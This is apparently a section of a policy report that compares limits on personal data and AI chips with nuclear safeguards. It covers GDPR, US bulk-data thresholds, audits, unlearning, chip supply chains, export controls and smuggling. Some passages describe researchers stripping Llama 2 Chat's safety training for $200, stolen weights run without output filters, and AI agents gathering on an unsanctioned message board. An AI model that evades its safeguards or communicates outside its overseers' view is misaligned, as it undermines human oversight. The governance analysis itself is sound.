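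Many organisations could not draw up a starting inventory of their data. The technology writer Mark Pesce, quoted in a comment on the blog post *Two In Two Days* (2015), found that most security executives cannot identify all the data their companies hold.

Unlike plutonium, data gives off no signal of its own. A disc holding 25 million people's records looks and weighs the same as a disc full of music. The Equifax thieves hid their copying in normal encrypted web traffic. An inspector who wanted to find a secret data store would need informants, access to the computers, or records of who bought the equipment.

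Data also has no equivalent of critical mass, the minimum amount of plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a given shape and surroundings. A single address can get someone killed if it reaches a violent former partner, while a billion weather readings endanger nobody's privacy. A legislator could set a limit of a million personal records, but the number would be a matter of judgement, like a speed limit.

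The danger of data depends heavily on who holds it. Véliz gives an example in the University of Oxford's *A ticking time bomb*. Before the Second World War the Netherlands kept careful records of its people's religion, and the Nazis used them to find and murder about 73 per cent of the country's Jews. In France, which kept no such records for privacy reasons, the figure was about 25 per cent. The two occupations differed in other ways, so the registers cannot explain the whole gap. But the Dutch records had been harmless under the government that compiled them. Plutonium is also more worrying in some hands than in others, but turning it into a weapon takes an industrial effort, whereas the Nazis could use the Dutch registers as they were.

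What a dataset can reveal also depends on other datasets. In a later essay for the security company Kaspersky, *Data – the new oil, or potential for a toxic oil spill?*, Doctorow describes a health authority that releases prescription records without patients' names. Someone who also has a leaked database of taxi journeys could match hospital trips with prescription times and infer who takes cancer drugs or antipsychotics. An inspector can determine how enriched a uranium sample is by measuring it, but nobody can certify the prescription records as safe by examining them alone, because the taxi company might leak its data next year.

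Data is easier to control than nuclear material in one respect. Engineers have no cheap way to make spent nuclear fuel harmless, but a company can erase a database that has not yet leaked, if it can find all the backups and acts in time. Véliz points out that wartime attackers tried to burn the Amsterdam registry and largely failed. In her view, the Dutch made two mistakes: they collected too much data and had no easy way to delete it in an emergency.

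### Whether nuclear language exaggerates the harm

Critics objected to Doctorow's comparison as soon as he made it. Another of Schneier's readers called it "a bit over the top", since a little missing plutonium is far more dangerous than a little lost data. A privacy lawyer's blog post about the column, *Cory Doctorow* (2008), suggested comparing data to heating oil instead. Many businesses need it, it makes an expensive mess if it leaks, and a sensible owner gets rid of an old tank. The Equifax settlement seems to support the critics, since it provides up to $425 million for 147 million people, or less than $3 each.

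Doctorow's later essay answers this best. Nobody can identify which drop of dioxin from a factory pipe will give a particular woman cancer, he writes, yet the law still holds polluters responsible. Harm from leaked data is similarly random, and it accumulates as criminals combine leaks. An average can also hide how unequally the harm falls. If one person in 1,000 among the 147 million lost $3,000 to fraud, the average loss would be $3, but 147,000 people would each have lost $3,000. After the child benefit discs went missing, the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson printed his own bank details in a newspaper to show that nobody could misuse them, and someone used them to set up a £500 payment to a charity.

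This answer succeeds because it drops the comparison with plutonium and compares data to dioxin, a pollutant, instead. Schneier had already called data the pollution problem of the information age, and wanted laws on how organisations produce, use and dispose of it. Governments deal with pollution mostly through national regulators, charges and liability, and those tools suit a harm that is widespread, uneven and hard to trace. International inspectors who measure how much data an organisation holds would add little, because that amount stays the same when someone steals a copy. The Dutch registers are the best argument for stricter controls, but only on records that would let a hostile government pick out a group of people to persecute. In those cases, the size of the collection matters less than whether it records people's religion, ethnicity or politics.

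### Protecting people and limiting AI

Large datasets are also an input to AI. Herr lists data, capital and energy as inputs to generative AI, which produces text and images. William Barr, then the US attorney general, said in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment* that thefts such as the one from Equifax could help China develop AI tools and help its spies choose targets.

Most of the data that endangers people does little to make a general AI model capable. Names, birth dates and social security numbers would teach a language model almost nothing about chemistry or programming, though they might help someone build a narrower system, such as one that looks for officials in financial trouble. A language model learns more from books, articles and program code, most of which would harm nobody if leaked. Herr's own example of the scale of AI training data is every book in the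 Library of Congress.

A limit on data can therefore protect people without slowing AI development, or do the reverse. Ceglowski's 90-day rule would protect people by erasing old location trails and browsing histories, but an AI developer could still train on books and code. A cap on the size of training datasets might slow that developer, but it would leave Equifax's files as they were. Even the slowdown might be small, because the later training that relies on automatic checks needs little new human writing. Proposals to limit AI development tend to focus on computing power for reasons like these.

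Some collections pose both problems. Herr cites Clearview AI, a company that has apparently gathered billions of photographs of faces from the internet without consent and made them searchable. A ban on such collecting would protect the people in the photographs and deprive the face-recognition system of its data. If a regulator instead orders a developer to delete a dataset after training, the dataset can no longer leak from the developer's servers, but the developer still has the model weights.

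## What limits on data collection would have to specify

A law can separately restrict how a company collects, stores, shares or trains models on personal data, and how long it keeps the data. Nuclear law has a rough counterpart for each restriction.

| Limit | Nearest nuclear control | Existing data rule |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may collect | Operating licence | Data minimisation in EU law |
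| How much it may hold in one place | Cap on a stock of material | No general rule |
| How long it may keep it | Duty to dispose of waste | Storage limitation in EU law |
| Who may receive it | Export control | US rule on bulk sensitive data |
| What it may train on it | Buyer's promise of peaceful use | EU rules on purpose, now under revision |

Whether limits on data collection could work depends on three of the seven premises. Data would have to be something AI developers cannot replace and governments can control. Legislators would need a measurable limit, and inspectors would have to detect breaches in time.

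### Collection and storage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits both the collection of personal data and how long it can be kept. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. A company that breaks these principles risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

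Neither principle sets a numerical limit, and the broader a company's purpose, the more data it can call necessary. A shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel is not allowed to demand a date of birth as well, but a credit bureau can argue that it needs a file on nearly every adult because compiling such files is its business.

The GDPR also differs from a licence in its timing. A reactor operator needs permission before starting, whereas a company usually decides for itself that it may collect data and defends the decision later if a regulator asks. Article 36, the provision closest to a licence, requires a company to consult the regulator before it begins if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The regulator normally has eight weeks to reply. Since the company writes the assessment, it largely controls whether the regulator hears of the plan.

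A cap on how much data a company can hold would be new. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped the country's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, and inspectors could weigh it. Bytes would be a poor unit for data because they don't reflect how many people the data covers. One person's genome takes up about 750 megabytes even in compact form, while a register of the religion of a million people takes up about 5 megabytes. Counting people makes more sense, but a company could spread its files among subsidiaries and search them together, so the law would have to treat stores under common control as one.

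Storage time is the easiest of these limits to express as a number. Ceglowski proposes a maximum of 90 days for behavioural data, which an inspector can check by looking for older records. Companies can prepare for deletion by encrypting each person's records with a separate key. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including old backups, but copies that someone has already decrypted remain readable.

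### Training data in Europe

The Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would loosen several of these rules. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving for business at €5 billion by 2029. EU governments agreed their position on the package's data provisions in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. The institutions would then negotiate the final text.

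White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected one of the Commission's larger changes, a narrower definition of personal data. But they kept a special provision for AI, now called Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the article would let a company claim a "legitimate interest" in using personal data to develop or run an AI system, without asking for consent. Developers often rely on this ground already, though its legality for training is disputed. People would keep the right to object. A separate, narrower exception covers health records and other sensitive data. Such data could be in a training set only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it.

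noyb's *AI*, from the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the plan "digital expropriation". It argues that nearly any use of personal data would become lawful if it happened in the context of AI, including the use of decades-old posts by people who never dealt with an AI company. The right to object would add nothing, because the GDPR already provides it. The main winners would be large American companies that have collected Europeans' data for years.

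On KIberblick's milder reading, a company relying on legitimate interest would still have to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned, as it always has. If so, a regulator could still stop a particular use, and noyb overstates the change. Even on this reading, Article 88bis would be weak compared with the conditions on nuclear exports. A uranium supplier obtains a promise of peaceful use before shipping anything, whereas under Article 88bis the developer would decide that its training was justified and the regulator would have to contest that afterwards.

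The EU's AI Act instead requires disclosure. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. In the Commission's template, the developer names large public datasets, describes licensed and private ones in general terms, and lists the web domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10 per cent. A newspaper can learn from this summary that a developer copied its site, but a person usually cannot find out whether the developer copied her posts.

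The summary does not limit what a developer may use, but a developer now risks penalties for a false one. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the EU AI Office sent to developers on 24 August.

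### The American thresholds

The closest legal counterpart to a significant quantity is in a US rule about who may receive data. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts dealings that would give Americans' data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people and companies with close ties to them. The department's *Data Security* overview describes the restrictions as "effectively export controls". Most of the restrictions apply only above a threshold.

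| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes, whole or partial | More than 100 people |
| Large-scale data on people's proteins or gene activity | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face images | More than 1,000 people |
| Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health data | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people |
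| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a social security number | More than 100,000 people |
| Locations at listed government sites, or data marketed as being about government personnel | Any amount |

The count covers dealings between the same American and foreign parties over 12 months. A dataset that mixes kinds of data is subject to the lowest threshold that applies to any of them.

Above the threshold, an American data broker may not sell to the listed countries, and nobody may give them access to genetic data. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) sets out the conditions under which other contracts, such as one with a Chinese software supplier, remain legal. The American company must follow federal security requirements, run a written compliance programme, commission an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years. The civil penalty can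 reach $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violator can go to prison for up to 20 years.

These numbers have a much weaker basis than the nuclear ones. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, is based on the amount needed to make a bomb, including losses in manufacture. The department ranked types of data by sensitivity and chose thresholds by order of magnitude, because it considered any finer choice too speculative. It asked the public for evidence twice and followed up with people who had commented on the numbers, but received nothing that could help it choose between, for example, 100 and 1,000.

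The department argues for low thresholds partly because, as it correctly says, a small sample can reveal a good deal about a whole population. Thresholds of this size cannot prevent that. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share with a given illness to within about three percentage points, whether the population is one million or 300 million. The thresholds do more to limit how many individuals a foreign agency could follow or blackmail.

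The thresholds also apply to each pair of parties separately. The department imagines 50 American sellers who each sell the same foreign buyer the genomes of 99 people, leaving the buyer with nearly 5,000. It uses this example to argue against higher thresholds, but each sale would also fall below the threshold it adopted. A separate ban on evasion would catch sellers who conspired, but not those who acted independently. To stop them, the government would need a central register that adds up each buyer's purchases from all sellers, much as the IAEA adds up a country's nuclear material from all its suppliers.

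A small dataset can also be very dangerous. Reporters from WIRED bought location data from a US broker and found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. A buyer of only those signals would be far below the threshold of 1,000 devices. The department removes the threshold for listed government sites, but the military sites it added to the list in the final rule are in the United States and its territories.

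What a buyer already knows matters less under the rule than in practice. A bare list of device addresses does not count as sensitive, even if the buyer could match the addresses to names using data from an unrelated seller. The list does count if the buyer asked for devices that had used the wireless network of a restaurant in a particular government building.

American and European officials also disagree about data in which people's identities are hidden. The US thresholds apply even when a seller has removed the names or encrypted the records, because the department expects foreign governments to find ways to identify people. KIberblick reports that the EU governments would treat records with codes in place of names as non-personal when the recipient cannot identify the people. A treaty would need a single definition of the data it covers, because a million coded medical records could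 be a hundred times the US limit and still fall outside EU data protection law.

The rule does not limit data collection inside the United States. A company could store the movements of every American adult without breaking the rule, as long as it gave nobody in the listed countries access to the data.

### What an audit could establish

Suppose a company declares that it holds the location histories of 2 million people, deletes them after 90 days and shares them with nobody. An inspector could start with its storage contracts and bills. If the company pays for ten times the space the declared data needs, the inspector asks what fills the rest, which may be backups or an undeclared database.

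To check the 90-day limit, the inspector could draw 300 of the company's 10,000 data files at random. If 1 per cent of the files contained older records, the chance of finding at least one such file would be 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. Logs of outgoing traffic might show that a business partner received a copy. The inspector could also have the company add fictitious customers with working email addresses. A message to one of those addresses would reveal a leak, but receiving no messages would be only weak evidence that the data was secure, because a spy who had the data would have no reason to email the customers.

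An employee who had copied everything before the audit would defeat all these checks. A phone that reports its position every ten minutes produces 12,960 records in 90 days, so 2 million phones produce about 26 billion. At 16 bytes each (four for the person, four for the time and eight for the position), the records total about 415 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The inspector would still find the declared data complete and in order. A search of the premises might turn up the drive, but it would not find a copy in another country.

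Audits are therefore more useful against carelessness than against deception. Equifax was careless, and an auditor who checked for expired certificates and unencrypted passwords could have prevented much of the damage. But inspectors would be unlikely to catch a government that secretly kept a copy of a database it had promised to destroy, unless an informant told them or some later use of the data revealed the copy.

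Timing is also a problem because stolen identities can be used at once, whereas inspectors who discover missing plutonium may still have time to act before anyone builds a bomb. Regulators rely heavily on companies to report their own leaks. The GDPR currently requires a report within 72 hours unless harm is unlikely. According to KIberblick, the EU governments want to extend this to 96 hours and require reports only where the risk to people is high. Regulators would have fewer trivial cases to process, but they would miss the kind of small failures that the NRC studies for early warning of accidents.

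### Deleting data and the models trained on it

The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the face measurements it had taken without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed using those photographs or measurements. It also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A similar order in 2022 covered a weight-loss app for children. European regulators can order erasure under the GDPR, and in 2024 the board that coordinates them accepted that they could order the erasure of a whole AI model.

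An order to destroy a model trained on unlawful data prevents a company from keeping the benefit of that data in the model's weights. The loss is tolerable for a small face-recognition model, but it would be a far heavier penalty for a large language model if only a tiny share of its training text was unlawful. In that case regulators and courts would probably prefer to remove only the unlawful data's effect on the model, but no one has a reliable and inexpensive way to do that.

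The difficulty comes from how training works. Each training example changes the weights slightly:

w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> − ηg(w<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

w<sub>t</sub> is the weights at step t, x<sub>t</sub> is the example, g is the direction in which the error on that example rises fastest, and η is the step size. The change at each step depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier examples. If a developer had left out the thousandth example, every later step would have been slightly different. Subtracting the change made on that example therefore does not remove its influence on the later steps.

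Removing the data by retraining from scratch works, but it means repeating the whole training run. For a model that took 10,000 chips 100 days to train, one deletion would take the same chips another 100 days. A developer can prepare by splitting the data into 100 parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. A deletion then requires retraining only one model, about 1 per cent of the work. But models trained on small parts of the data tend to be much weaker than one trained on all of it.

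Cheaper methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. An auditor can confirm that the model no longer reveals someone's address in response to the questions tried, but a differently worded question or a little more training may bring the address back. Under the EU governments' exception for sensitive data, a company that cannot delete such data must keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. An output filter could keep the data out of the outputs, but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

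### Whether limiting data would limit AI

A cap on training text would slow developers only to the extent that they lacked substitutes. Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 how a language model's prediction error depends on the amount of text it learns from. In their formula, the error due to limited data is proportional to 1/D<sup>0.28</sup>, where D is the amount of text. Halving the text raises this part of the error by about 21 per cent, and cutting the text to a twelfth doubles it. Small differences in error can affect what a model is able to do, so a severe cap would set developers back, but a mild one would have little effect, particularly since developers can train on the same text several times.

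They can also use synthetic data, which is text that a model has written. This works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Unchecked synthetic text is riskier, because models trained repeatedly on other models' output tend to copy errors and lose rare knowledge. Synthetic data would make a legal limit hard to define. Safeguards on uranium extend to any plutonium that a reactor makes from it. A data rule could likewise extend to everything written by a model trained on forbidden records, but no test of a text can show whether it came from such a model.

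Licensed data is another substitute. If the law required permission for every book and article, developers would pay publishers. noyb fears that loose rules favour companies with large stores of personal data, but strict rules could favour much the same companies, because they are among the richest and could pay most for licences.

Data that developers have already copied weakens any new limit. Large collections of web pages have been free to download for years, and nobody can take back the copies. A ban on further copying would leave existing developers with their archives and put newcomers at a disadvantage. The US rule does not ban such copying, because it excludes data that is lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, a category that includes most of the web text in a language model's training set.

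Limits on data could have more effect on specialised systems than on general-purpose models, because the data that specialised systems need comes closer to being both indispensable and controllable. A company cannot build a good model of how genes cause disease without genetic data from many people, and hospitals and laboratories control much of that data. One reason the department gives for regulating data on proteins and gene activity is that foreign governments might use it to train AI for military purposes.

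### Governments' own collections

The strictest of these rules exempt the organisations with the greatest powers to collect data. The GDPR does not apply to national security, which EU countries regulate themselves, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The US rule exempts the federal government's official business. American intelligence agencies can therefore buy location data that a broker may not sell to China. In 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a report acknowledging that they buy such commercial data.

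Domestic law can still constrain a government. In October 2026, federal judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, had illegally shared millions of employees' records with the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team. She found that the government had given no credible explanation of why the team needed them, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The ruling came well over a year after the team first got access.

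No treaty caps the data that a state may collect or provides for inspectors to count it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy but sets no quantities. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention says that personal data must not be excessive for its purpose, but it lets governments depart from this rule to protect state security. Neither the United States nor China has joined the convention. A treaty that limited intelligence collections would require each government to show foreign inspectors what data its intelligence agencies hold and about whom, and the inspectors still could not tell whether a copy existed elsewhere. Export controls avoid this problem because a government can impose them on its own companies without anyone else's consent, but they do not limit what that government collects.

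## Whether computing power can be controlled like uranium and plutonium

Data fits the second premise badly because AI developers can copy it and often find substitutes for it. Chips fit it better because nobody can download them and two companies cannot use the same capacity at once.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments could control AI through its chips.

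- **Detectable.** Large clusters of chips fill industrial buildings and draw a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user by disconnecting it.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, which puts an upper limit on training compute.
- **Concentrated.** A handful of companies control the main steps of production.

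Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four criteria, and rate data, algorithms and skilled people no higher than medium on any. They also argue that computing power is essential to leading developers. The computing power used to train notable models grew about 350-million-fold in 13 years, much faster than chips improved, because developers kept buying more chips.

### The supply chain

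Nvidia, which designs AI chips, had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Factories called fabs print the designs onto silicon in many layers. The finest patterns require a lithography machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

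*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the next steps in chip production. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as the processor can use it. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and no other company can match its scale or the proportion of its chips that work.

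The finished chips go into data centres. Outside China, most of the rented computing capacity that could train a large model belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three companies and Meta are also Nvidia's largest customers, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

This chain is narrower than the market for nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments agree on common export rules, controls a list of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a fab for leading AI chips today, or probably for some years, because it would be too large and complex.

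The chip supply chain is narrow, which gives power to the few governments that host its companies. Governments outside that group have a strong reason to develop their own suppliers, and they can do so openly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that the period in which this concentration makes chip controls practical is getting shorter, and that some of the technology needed to verify a treaty may take as long as that period to develop and install.

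### How chips differ from fissile material

| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Radiation, and traces that remain in a building | Heat and power use while running |
| Legitimate users | Some governments, reactor operators and laboratories | Companies, universities and public bodies in almost every field |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Around five years before newer chips are much cheaper to run |
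| Cost | Mainly that of an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a separation plant | Tens of thousands of dollars each, on a commercial market |
| After use | Destroyed in a bomb, or partly turned into waste in a reactor | Unchanged and ready for the next task |
| Use from another country | Impossible | Routine, over the internet |

Chips are not radioactive, which matters most at borders. A detector at a port can pick up some nuclear material inside a container, but a crate of chips resembles any other crate of electronics. Chips also keep no physical record of what they were used for. The mix of isotopes in plutonium shows roughly how long the fuel spent in a reactor, but an inspector would need logs or saved files to tell a chip that has trained a forbidden model from one that has forecast the weather.

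Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect because they have a shorter useful life. A buyer cut off from new chips falls further behind each year, even though its old ones keep working, whereas a buyer cut off from plutonium can use its existing stock for centuries.

Controlling AI chips looks less difficult judged by quantity than by the number of users, because a cheat would need a larger share of the world's chips than of its plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. A cluster of 10,000 would be 0.05 per cent of them. The eight kilograms of plutonium in a significant quantity are less than 0.002 per cent of the world's separated plutonium, which exceeds 500 tonnes.

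But chip records are much worse. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. One per cent of those would be enough for three clusters of 10,000 chips each.

Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. Governments have found centrifuges harder to control than enriched uranium. The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before it was exposed in 2004. Inspectors could still look for the enriched uranium that Khan's customers had to produce, but they would have more trouble finding the computer file that a developer produces with smuggled chips.

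### Copying a trained model

The most serious weakness in the comparison with uranium and plutonium is that a trained model is a file, which can be copied. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 100 days to train a model with a trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would let a thief copy them in a little over two hours. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, less than a thousandth of the number used in training, have enough memory to run the model.

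A stolen bomb design is much less useful, because the thief still needs new fissile material for every bomb. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research showing that countries have often been unable to build nuclear weapons from design information alone.

Someone who steals model weights can also remove the model's safety training cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment on Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. With $200 and a single chip, researchers retrained the model to comply with the vast majority of harmful requests.

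Serving a model to millions of customers still takes many chips, as supporters of chip controls can point out, but an attack can be much smaller. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If 1,200 agents, about as many as METR found on the unsanctioned message board in July 2026, each produced 50 tokens a second using a model with a trillion weights, they would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. This would take 120 chips at a full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, and perhaps several hundred in practice. A regulator who can find every cluster of 10,000 chips might easily miss a cluster of several hundred.

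Chip controls therefore have to take effect before training, and the developer must then keep the weights secure. The weights of many capable models are already public, and chip controls cannot recall them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before the weights of advanced models become widely available.

The United States has so far moved away from controlling model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required exporters to get permission before sending many countries the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the controls on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting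 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### A general-purpose technology in private hands

Many critics think the comparison fails even without considering whether AI can be copied. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear regime an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and the essay argues that AI has no such ingredient. It also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Afina and Lewis similarly call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because companies design it for mass use.

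Chips have many uses, so a limit on them also affects people who want to design drugs or translate documents. This makes controls more burdensome but not impossible. Sastry and colleagues would regulate only industrial clusters and exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, so a university that runs a small model on a few chips would notice little. The burden would fall on large cloud companies and their customers, and it would grow if ordinary businesses came to need clusters of that size.

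The AI Frontiers essay also argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is all or nothing, since even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. The value of AI rises gradually with performance. A rival with second-rate chips can still have useful military software, so denying it the best chips achieves less than denying it plutonium. But leaks are also less serious when value rises gradually. Smuggling 1,000 chips to a country that wants a million barely helps it, while smuggling enough plutonium for one bomb defeats the control completely.

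Stewart (2023), one of the critics Hatz cites, shares Cha's concern about the role of private organisations. A government can regulate companies on its own territory more easily than it can regulate a foreign state. Commercial incentives are a harder problem, because the governments that first produced fissile material had little reason to sell it widely, while Nvidia grew by selling chips to almost anyone.

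Stewart also observes, according to Sastry and colleagues, that nuclear controls developed over decades in response to crises and remain a patchwork. This may be the strongest of these objections. The NPT could still be useful when it was signed in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, because a country that wanted a bomb still had to obtain fissile material. If a treaty on chips came 23 years late, the weights of dangerous models would already be on many computers.

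### Falling chip requirements

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips in about two months. A model of roughly similar ability that Meta had released five months earlier took about 11 times as many chip-hours. DeepSeek then published V3's weights.

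Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the number of chips needed after t months would be

N(t) = N<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/8</sup>

With better training methods, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 440 in three years, even if chips got no faster. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but no design works below a certain minimum. Nobody knows whether AI training has a comparable minimum, or how high it would be.

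Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most chips. Developers also use efficiency gains to build better models, so the leading model needs more computing even as last year's needs less. Control over the largest clusters remains useful if the worry is that one country will have far better AI than its rivals. It is less useful against a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the model stays just as dangerous when it is no longer the best, and many more people can afford to train it.

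Specialised models may never have needed large clusters. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what a general model such as GPT-4 took. A control aimed at large clusters would not cover a model that designed pathogens and needed similarly little computing power to train.

Chip controls, then, can only delay most dangerous capabilities. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls may affect "when" a capability becomes available rather than "whether" it does. The AI Frontiers essay also says that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up. If the computing power needed for a capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips reaches the same capability after 8 × log<sub>2</sub>10 months, or a little over two years. The delay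 would be shorter if the developer stole the weights, and longer if the rival kept its training methods secret.

A two-year delay could be valuable if governments and companies used it to repair vulnerable software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or learn how to test models properly. Nuclear controls also only cause delay, since a determined state with enough money and engineers can eventually make its own fissile material, but that delay has usually been far longer than two years.

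### The record of US export controls

The closest real test of chip control began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called these restrictions "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The restrictions differ from nuclear safeguards because China never agreed to them and no inspectors check where the chips go.

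Nvidia responded by designing chips just inside the limits. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, met the 2022 rules. After the government tightened them in 2023, Nvidia offered the slower H20. When a limit is based on a chip's performance, the manufacturer knows exactly what it may still sell, and the buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

American policy has also changed direction several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In August it approved the sales in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds, and in December President Trump approved the far more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. These shares give the government a financial reason to approve sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined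 for China* (2026) explains that since 15 January 2026 officials have considered applications for chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Smuggling is the best-known failure of chip controls. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Nvidia's sales figures are a poor guide to where its chips go. In its 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 per cent of revenue, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent. The gap does not prove smuggling, because companies often send their invoices through Singapore for ordinary reasons. But an IAEA inspector could do little with uranium accounts that recorded billing addresses rather than the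 location of the uranium.

*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) describes an allegation of smuggling worth $2 billion. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy 50,000 chips. This is about 0.25 per cent of the world's stock, but enough for five clusters of 10,000 chips each. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. Better checks on buyers might have prevented that approval without any new technology.

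Chinese companies have also been able to use advanced chips without importing them. Quartz (2026) reports that some may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. Others can rent computing time in foreign data centres. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, introduced a rule on such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide computing equivalent to more than roughly 760 H200 chips to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.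 The rule came four years after the first controls and is too recent to judge.

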